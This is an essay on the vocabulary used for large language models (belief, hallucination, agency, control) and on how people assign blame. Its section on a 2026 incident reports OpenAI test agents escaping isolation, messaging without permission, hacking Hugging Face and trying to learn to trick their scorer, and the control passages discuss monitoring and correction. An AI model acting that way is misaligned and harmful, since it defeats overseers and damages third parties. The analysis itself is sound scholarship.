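### Cheap beliefs and missing desires

A spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold would also pass the kidney test, probably with a perfect score, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes this kind of objection to the whole approach, arguing that it attributes too many mental states to AI systems.

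An interpretationist could reply that the spreadsheet answers only one question, while the LLM is consistent about kidneys, werewolves and experiments. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and a system has more of it when a single set of attributed beliefs predicts more kinds of its behaviour. People who want a sharp line between things that have beliefs and things that don't will find this unsatisfying.

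The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by adding the prefix "quasi-". A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and "quasi-desires" are defined in the same way. With these terms, people can discuss the behaviour without first agreeing on what real belief is or whether the system has any. Chalmers admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

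Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be very informative. By the same standard, the early chatbot ELIZA quasi-desired to learn more about its users. He also points out that an instruction to play a villain can reverse what an LLM seems to believe, and proposes talking about what systems "predict" and "steer" towards instead. But the term "quasi-belief" can be supplemented with a measure such as Smolin and Wilder's, which can show how widely and consistently a quasi-belief guides behaviour. ELIZA would presumably score badly on it.

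There is much less evidence about wanting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The paper finds that "language agents", programs that use an LLM to plan and act, could have both beliefs and desires under almost all the theories it considers.

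Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so the same behaviour can fit several pairs of beliefs and desires. A chatbot that recommends a nonexistent book might want to inform the user and believe that the book exists, or it might want to please the user and have no view about whether the book exists. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by telling the models what each outcome was worth, so their results support saying that the models have beliefs much more than saying that they have desires. To test for a desire, researchers would have to leave the goal unstated and see whether the system kept pursuing the same outcome when they blocked the obvious route. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs meet the main conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence about stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

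### Beliefs that belong to a character

Congdon's villain suggests that a belief might belong to a part the model plays and not to the model itself. Shanahan developed this idea after 2022. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), he and his colleagues Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds discuss a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names one. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. A person who had thought of a pencil would name the pencil every time. Shanahan and his colleagues conclude that the model holds many possible characters open at once and that the conversation gradually narrows them down. (A newer model that writes out reasoning first could settle on an object there.)

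Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) describes a version of the simulator picture in which later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. This helps predict what happens when a user asks for a villain, because the model can produce another character while keeping what it learned about the world.

It is still an open question whether anyone in the conversation believes anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the character is an illusion. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) recounts his argument that a data centre in Vancouver might compute one reply, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the one after that, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, since the doctors are still different people however good their notes are.

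Keeling and Street reply that the data centres often run exact copies of one model. If the second doctor were an exact copy of the first, with the same memories and habits, the comparison would no longer count against continuity. They accept that this reply fails when a product sends different messages to different models.

Keeling and Street mainly argue that a user and an LLM create the assistant character between them, so the character was never inside the model. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two players jointly create a ruthless queen and a servile bard, each player predicting what the other's character will do. They call the assistant character a "real pattern", Dennett's term, because anyone who wants to predict the conversation has to mention the character's beliefs. Calculating everything that happens in the computers and the user's brain isn't feasible.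 Keeling and Street think the character really has those beliefs, but they take no position on whether it is conscious.

This account largely moves the dispute from models to characters, because people can still disagree about whether a character has beliefs just because attributing them predicts its behavior. The account also fits a conversation better than it fits a programming agent that works overnight with nobody replying, even though attributing beliefs may predict the agent's behavior just as well.

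Still, it can be useful to ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. Suppose a chatbot playing a flat-earther insists that the Earth is flat but gives correct flight times from Sydney to Santiago. The character's stated belief predicts the first behavior, and something the model learned about a round Earth predicts the second. Smolin and Wilder found a similar division on a smaller scale. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing from. Both what a model learned in training and what it has just written affect its answers, so "the model believes" and "the model believes in this conversation" can be different claims.

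In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of the characters AI systems role-play as conscious. He also doesn't think the term "role play" settles the question, and he uses Wittgenstein's later philosophy to approach it without assuming a hidden inner realm.

### One false citation, five descriptions

The choice of verb matters in practice when something goes wrong. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a source and gets a plausible reference to a book that nobody wrote. Each common description suggests a cause and something to do about it:

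| Description | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| It lied | It believed there was no such book and meant to mislead | Train it to be honest |
| It hallucinated | It misperceived something | Repair the fault or improve its information |
| It confabulated | It filled a gap in memory without noticing | Let it look books up, and train it to admit gaps |
| It bullshitted | It was indifferent to whether the book exists | Change what training rewards, and don't rely on it for facts |
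| It produced an error | None in particular | Check the output |

The strongest claim is that an AI system "lied". As Smolin and Wilder note, deception means knowingly misleading someone, so evaluators need a way to establish what a model believes before they can measure lying.

"Hallucinated" is the usual term for an LLM's false references, and perhaps the least apt. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that it wrongly suggests that an LLM normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. An LLM produces true and false references by the same process. They think "confabulated" has a similar fault, because it also implies that a process that normally conveys the truth has gone wrong.

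"ChatGPT is bullshit" prefers the term "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which, unlike the "hard" kind, doesn't require an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. This description avoids crediting ChatGPT with a secret belief about the facts, and explains why fluent writing is no sign of accuracy.

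However, some evidence suggests that models aren't completely indifferent to truth. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Shanahan mentions that developers can also train models on human judgements of factual accuracy. A model may therefore contain useful information about which references are doubtful and still write a doubtful one in a confident tone. In that case, a good remedy would be to make the wording reflect that information.

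To test which description best fits the student's chatbot, a researcher could return to the point just before the false reference and generate the reply many times. If the title and author changed every time, the model was probably filling a gap with an invented reference. If the same false title kept appearing, and the model also rated the book as likely to exist and would bet on it, "mistaken" would be a better word than any in the table. If the model consistently treated the book as nonexistent but still cited it to the student, "lied" would start to seem reasonable, though the researcher would also want evidence that misleading the student served some goal. Asking in a new conversation would be a weaker test, because the model might answer differently without the earlier text.

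The language people use for AI may also change how they think about themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that people may start to describe human thought as "pattern completion" or "hallucination" because they wrongly assume that things that write alike must think alike. He presents this as a hypothesis and has no direct evidence yet of how common it is.

### What mechanical wording leaves out

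"It produced an error" is a safe description because it claims little. Someone could go further and describe everything an LLM does in terms of tokens and weights. One reason to try this is Ibrahim and Cheng's worry that comparing LLMs to humans can limit research. They also question evaluating LLMs with tests written for people. A bar exam tests skills that vary among law graduates. Examiners don't think to test skills that every graduate has, but an LLM may lack some of them.

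Describing an AI system in terms of its weights lets people predict almost nothing about its behaviour unless they run the model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, concludes from this that nobody can safely extrapolate from test cases to new ones. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic about some behaviour. An observer who knows only that a capable model "thinks this patient is probably ill" can predict most of its decisions about the patient. Anyone who refuses to use such descriptions loses this way of predicting the model's decisions, although it does not provide the guarantee of safety that Worden wants.

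Researchers have looked for weaker terms than "knowledge". Shanahan praises a paper by Meng and colleagues for using "factual associations" instead. According to Freire and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts. Goddu and colleagues object that LLMs "don't know anything" and that even this limited credit is dangerous because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. A new term can prevent that only if readers remember how it differs from "knowledge", which may be harder when the term includes that word, as "instrumental knowledge" does.

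*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives people a reasonable but revisable basis for attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to LLMs, as long as these words imply little about what minds are. It recommends much more caution about attributing consciousness. On this view, someone could write that a chatbot "believes" a patient is ill without suggesting that it feels anything about the patient.

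### What developers choose to write

AI companies differ in the words they use for their own products. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It refers to Claude as "it" and as a new kind of entity, but also uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic says it uses these words because Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason with human concepts anyway, and because some human-like qualities may be desirable. The document leaves open whether Claude is conscious or has moral status.

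Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued for the opposite approach in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He worries about "seemingly conscious AI", which would have such convincing memory, personality and apparent motives that people would campaign for its rights. He wants companies to build systems that present themselves only as AI and don't claim to have feelings or desires.

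Suleyman and Anthropic disagree less about the facts than this contrast suggests. Suleyman sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is. Suleyman mainly worries about what users will come to believe, while Anthropic is also trying to influence what the model does. Anthropic and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, both sell chatbots, so neither is a disinterested judge of how a chatbot should sound.

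Anthropic's choice also complicates McDermott's complaint. Calling a loop "UNDERSTAND" doesn't change what the loop does, but Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so a sentence about Claude valuing honesty can make Claude's replies more honest. The sentence is partly an instruction, and someone still has to test the replies to find out whether it is also a true description.

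## Whether to call an AI system an agent, and who controls it

Companies that sell "AI agents" such as Claude Code use "agent" to mean little more than a program that can take actions as well as produce text. Philosophers and lawyers often use the word for someone who acts for reasons and whom others can fairly blame. A reader who confuses these senses may blame an AI agent, rather than its maker, for damage the agent does.

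### Four requirements for agency

Under the least demanding definition, a functional one, an agent is anything that pursues a goal and adjusts what it does in response to feedback. Other definitions also require an agent to act for reasons, to have interests of its own, or to be answerable, meaning that others can fairly blame it, ask it to explain itself and expect it to make amends.

| System | Pursues a goal using feedback | Acts for reasons | Has interests of its own | Is answerable |
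|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with one goal and one response | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Disputed | No | No |
| Chatbot | Partly: it adapts to replies but does little outside the chat | Disputed | No good evidence | No |
| LLM with tools | Yes: it runs code, reads the error and tries again | Disputed, with more behaviour to go on | No good evidence | No |

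Whether a system acts for reasons depends largely on whether it has beliefs and desires, so people who disagree about the second question will also disagree about the first. Whether it has interests is a separate question, since a chess program aims at checkmate but is no worse off if it loses.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts a functional definition of agency. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that LLMs use statistics on the form of a text to do what people do by understanding its meaning. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his talks, describes this as "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence". On this view, a system can solve problems and cause serious harm without understanding or intending anything.

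In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier rejects Floridi's claim that LLMs have no intelligence and questions his claim that they are agents. Van Lier wants to keep the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to", which excludes a thermostat because it isn't up to the thermostat whether the furnace comes on.

In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three stricter conditions for autonomous agency, drawing on theories that tie the mind to a living body. An agent must produce and maintain itself by its own activity, generate its own goals or norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar would seem to pass, because it dies if it doesn't feed. An LLM's answers don't keep it in existence, and its goals come from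 training and from users. Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", say that an LLM fails the third condition only in part. That failure looks smaller in a programming agent that works for hours after one instruction.

If this definition counts a bacterium as an agent but not an LLM that breaks into a company's servers, it is a poor guide to which systems need monitoring. It may be more useful for identifying systems that can be harmed.

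In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the idea of artificial agency by describing a system with a profile on five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. The dimensions are how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A chess program plans well but affects only the board, while a thermostat heats a house without planning at all. Connecting a chatbot to a bank account increases its direct effect on the world without changing its weights, and classifying it only as an agent or not an agent would miss that change.

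In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they "operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That description fits a chess program better than an LLM, because developers choose what to reward during an LLM's training but do not program the resulting habits.

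### What a controller can guarantee

"Control" also means something different for a thermostat than for an LLM. Someone who sets a thermostat can be sure what the furnace will do, unless something breaks. A programmer who writes a rule gets a similar guarantee for every case the rule covers. If a bank's software refuses transfers above £1,000, a tester can confirm this by reading the code. But the rule doesn't prevent someone from sending £5,000 in five transfers of £1,000.

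An instruction in words is weaker, because the recipient has to interpret it. A company that tells its chatbot never to give medical advice can guarantee that those words are in the model's context window, but not that the model will treat a question about a rash as medical.

Training gives the developer only a statistical assurance. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of such a clean result is

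(1 − p)^1000

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. With a million requests a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures daily, and the calculation holds only if users' requests resemble the ones in the test.

A supervisor who can stop the system doesn't need to know in advance what it will do. What the supervisor can limit is how much happens after something goes wrong:

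further actions = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

An agent that takes 30 actions a minute will take another 300 if its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice and stop it. A supervisor who approves requests out of habit, as most Claude Code testers did with the dangerous command, may not notice at all.

Developers usually combine several kinds of control. For example, they can write a rule that blocks a learned system from the internet whatever its weights are, but the block is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

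### Normal technology, or something grown

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They don't use the word to mean that AI is unimportant.

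Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this badly underestimates the problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not what the finished weights do. Engineers therefore can't choose what a system will end up pursuing, and may not find out until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

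Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such arguments that organisations can control an AI system mainly through measures outside the model, such as limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They also expect organisations to want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before letting it make important decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a weaker system is little evidence of how one that can get round the safeguards will behave, and that people might not survive to learn from their first failure with such a system.

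The two slogans don't contradict each other, because a technology can be grown and still be normal. Brewers grew yeast for thousands of years without knowing what it was, and controlled it by temperature and cleanliness. But yeast doesn't look for ways around those controls, so the comparison holds only while AI systems are poor at defeating the controls around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to have time to improve those controls as AI systems spread, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't. Knowing how developers make today's systems won't settle which pair is right.

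### Words for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the agents' transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The companies, investigators and journalists largely agree on what happened but describe it very differently.

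OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks and referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by describing "OpenAI agents" that "coordinated a multi-day hack". Greenblatt (2026), who took part in that investigation, reports the agents' reasons for joining the hack in a summary of the findings and adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

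Journalists' descriptions varied more. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the hack a "rogue AI incident", though an earlier Fortune article (2026) had said the AI was "just completing a task". MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) said the models "escaped a testing environment". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the company the subject, writing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Willison's title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), attributes the attack to OpenAI but calls it accidental.

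The table adds "misconfigured", the word engineers might use for an ordinary machine with a wrong setting.

| Wording | Cause it suggests | Who seems responsible | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" | The AI turned against its makers | The AI | Stop AI from rebelling |
| "Escaped" | Something that wanted to get out found a gap | The AI, and whoever built the enclosure | Stronger walls |
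| "Motivated" | The agents had a goal that the attack served | The agents, and whoever trained them | Find out what produced the goal |
| "Just completing a task" | The agents followed their assignment too far | Whoever set the task | Clearer tasks and limits |
| "Misaligned" | Training left the wrong tendencies | The developer, though the word doesn't name it | Change the training |
| "Missed warning signs" | People failed to supervise | OpenAI | Better monitoring and faster responses |
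| "Accidental" | Nobody at OpenAI meant it to happen | OpenAI, for carelessness at most | More care |
| "Misconfigured" | Somebody chose a wrong setting | The staff who set up the test | Correct the setting |

Of these descriptions, "rogue" and "misconfigured" fit the published evidence less well than others. "Rogue" suggests that the system broke with what its developer had taught it, but OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced attempts to probe beyond the limits of a task, and thinks this may have contributed to the attack. "Misconfigured" is too narrow for a failure that involved training, monitoring and isolation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

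The description of the AI as "just completing a task" came with the claim that it didn't know it was hacking. That claim is hard to reconcile with written reasoning OpenAI published later. In it, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Such text may leave out much of what produced an action, but here it shows that the question of authorization at least came up.

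Describing the agents' motives explains why many of them carried on when they already had the answers they were looking for, which the plainer wording leaves unexplained. According to Greenblatt, they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. An observer who knew about this false belief could have predicted that they would continue, even though the assigned task alone would have suggested that they would stop.

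The investigators focused on what the agents did partly because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether the company's safeguards had worked. Axios was writing about the company's response, and it had grounds for its wording. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, and that the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message channel. Someone who read only one of these accounts could blame the agents alone or the company alone.

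### Experiments on blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide blame between a person and an AI. About 320 British and American participants each read one of five stories in which someone's bank account was hacked, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average gap between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants.

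| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

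The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but in that story the user had asked only for money, which gave participants a good reason to be lenient. The user's blame did not change further when the AI was also given its own goal. Participants judged a human who decided to hack more harshly than an AI that made the same choice, with scores of 94 and 74.

In another experiment, with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Blame for the developer averaged 78 and 82 in the two versions. When the AI had chosen to hack, blame for the user was 36, compared with 50 when the story had no developer, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Blame for the user was lower still, at 28, when the story described the AI as two parts, an LLM that plans and an "agentic tool" that acts. These comparisons use groups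 recruited for separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. Participants who thought the AI was highly blameworthy were still quite willing to blame its developer.

Some evidence suggests that people hold companies less responsible when they see a mind in the company's product. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people to divide responsibility for wrongs based on real events, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a share 3.8 percentage points larger for the AI and 3.0 smaller for the company. Both effects are fairly small (Cohen's f² of 0.12 and 0.04), and because the shares had to add up to 100, a larger share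 for the AI always meant less for the others. In follow-up experiments, Joo described the AI as having a name, a height and hobbies, and reports that seeing a mind in an AI increases blame for it.

Changing only the grammar has a less certain effect. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", whose bad advice put people in hospital. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the instrument version, "a recommendation" for the cure "was generated by" it. On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 out of 100 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. They rated the company's responsibility at 72 and 69.

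Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agent wording shifts responsibility from the company to the AI. They base this on statistical models that account for each student's experience with AI, in which the wording made less experienced students hold the AI more responsible (p = 0.032). On the plain average, however, students held the company slightly more responsible under agent wording, so the finding needs repeating with a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

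People who are told they can't blame an AI system don't necessarily blame the company behind it instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Participants shifted some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgements where they had first blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

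This can cost a victim a lot of money. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share, someone who lost $100,000 and was 1 per cent at fault recovers $99,000. Under a stricter American doctrine called contributory negligence, the same person recovers nothing. Every participant received the news about legal persons, so no group judged the case twice without it. Some jurors may have changed their figures just because they had thought about the case again.

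### "Agent" and "tool"

The main worry about calling an AI system an "agent" is that companies will use the label to avoid liability. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended on culpability, designers and operators could escape liability by pointing to a system's autonomy. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it in 2024.

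The tribunal didn't need to show that the chatbot lacked agency, because an employer can be liable for what an employee does, and an employee is an agent in every sense in the table at the start of this section. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses this comparison to defend the word "agentic", which it applies to algorithms in a narrow sense that excludes responsibility. *Governing AI Agents* also quotes a proposal by Ayres and Balkin that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Under such a rule, calling a product an agent wouldn't help a company in court, though it might still help with the public.

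The word "tool" has the opposite fault. When a tool causes an accident, people look first to the user, even if the user asked for nothing harmful. A company that thinks of its system as a tool may also test whether it does what people ask and neglect to test what else it does. People who call a system a tool can still blame it, too. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* describes research in which participants insisted that AI driving assistants were just tools but still held them partly responsible for how the drivers did.

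*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reports a consensus that AI systems lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires. It adds that the responsible person can still be hard to identify, because so many people influence what a system does. Sometimes there may be no such person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that when an AI with no identifiable owner causes harm, the law could sanction the AI itself. A court could presumably seize the system's money or have it shut down. Whether this would deter other systems depends on whether they change their behaviour in response, which is a matter of functional agency rather than guilt.

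Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people remain the source of its objectives and constraints. The term avoids both errors, but it is a little awkward. Carro and Lagnado also used it more narrowly, for only the part of a system that acts. Writers can often avoid a new term by naming the people as well as the machine. For example, a writer can identify both what the agents did and who was in a position to prevent it by writing "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards."
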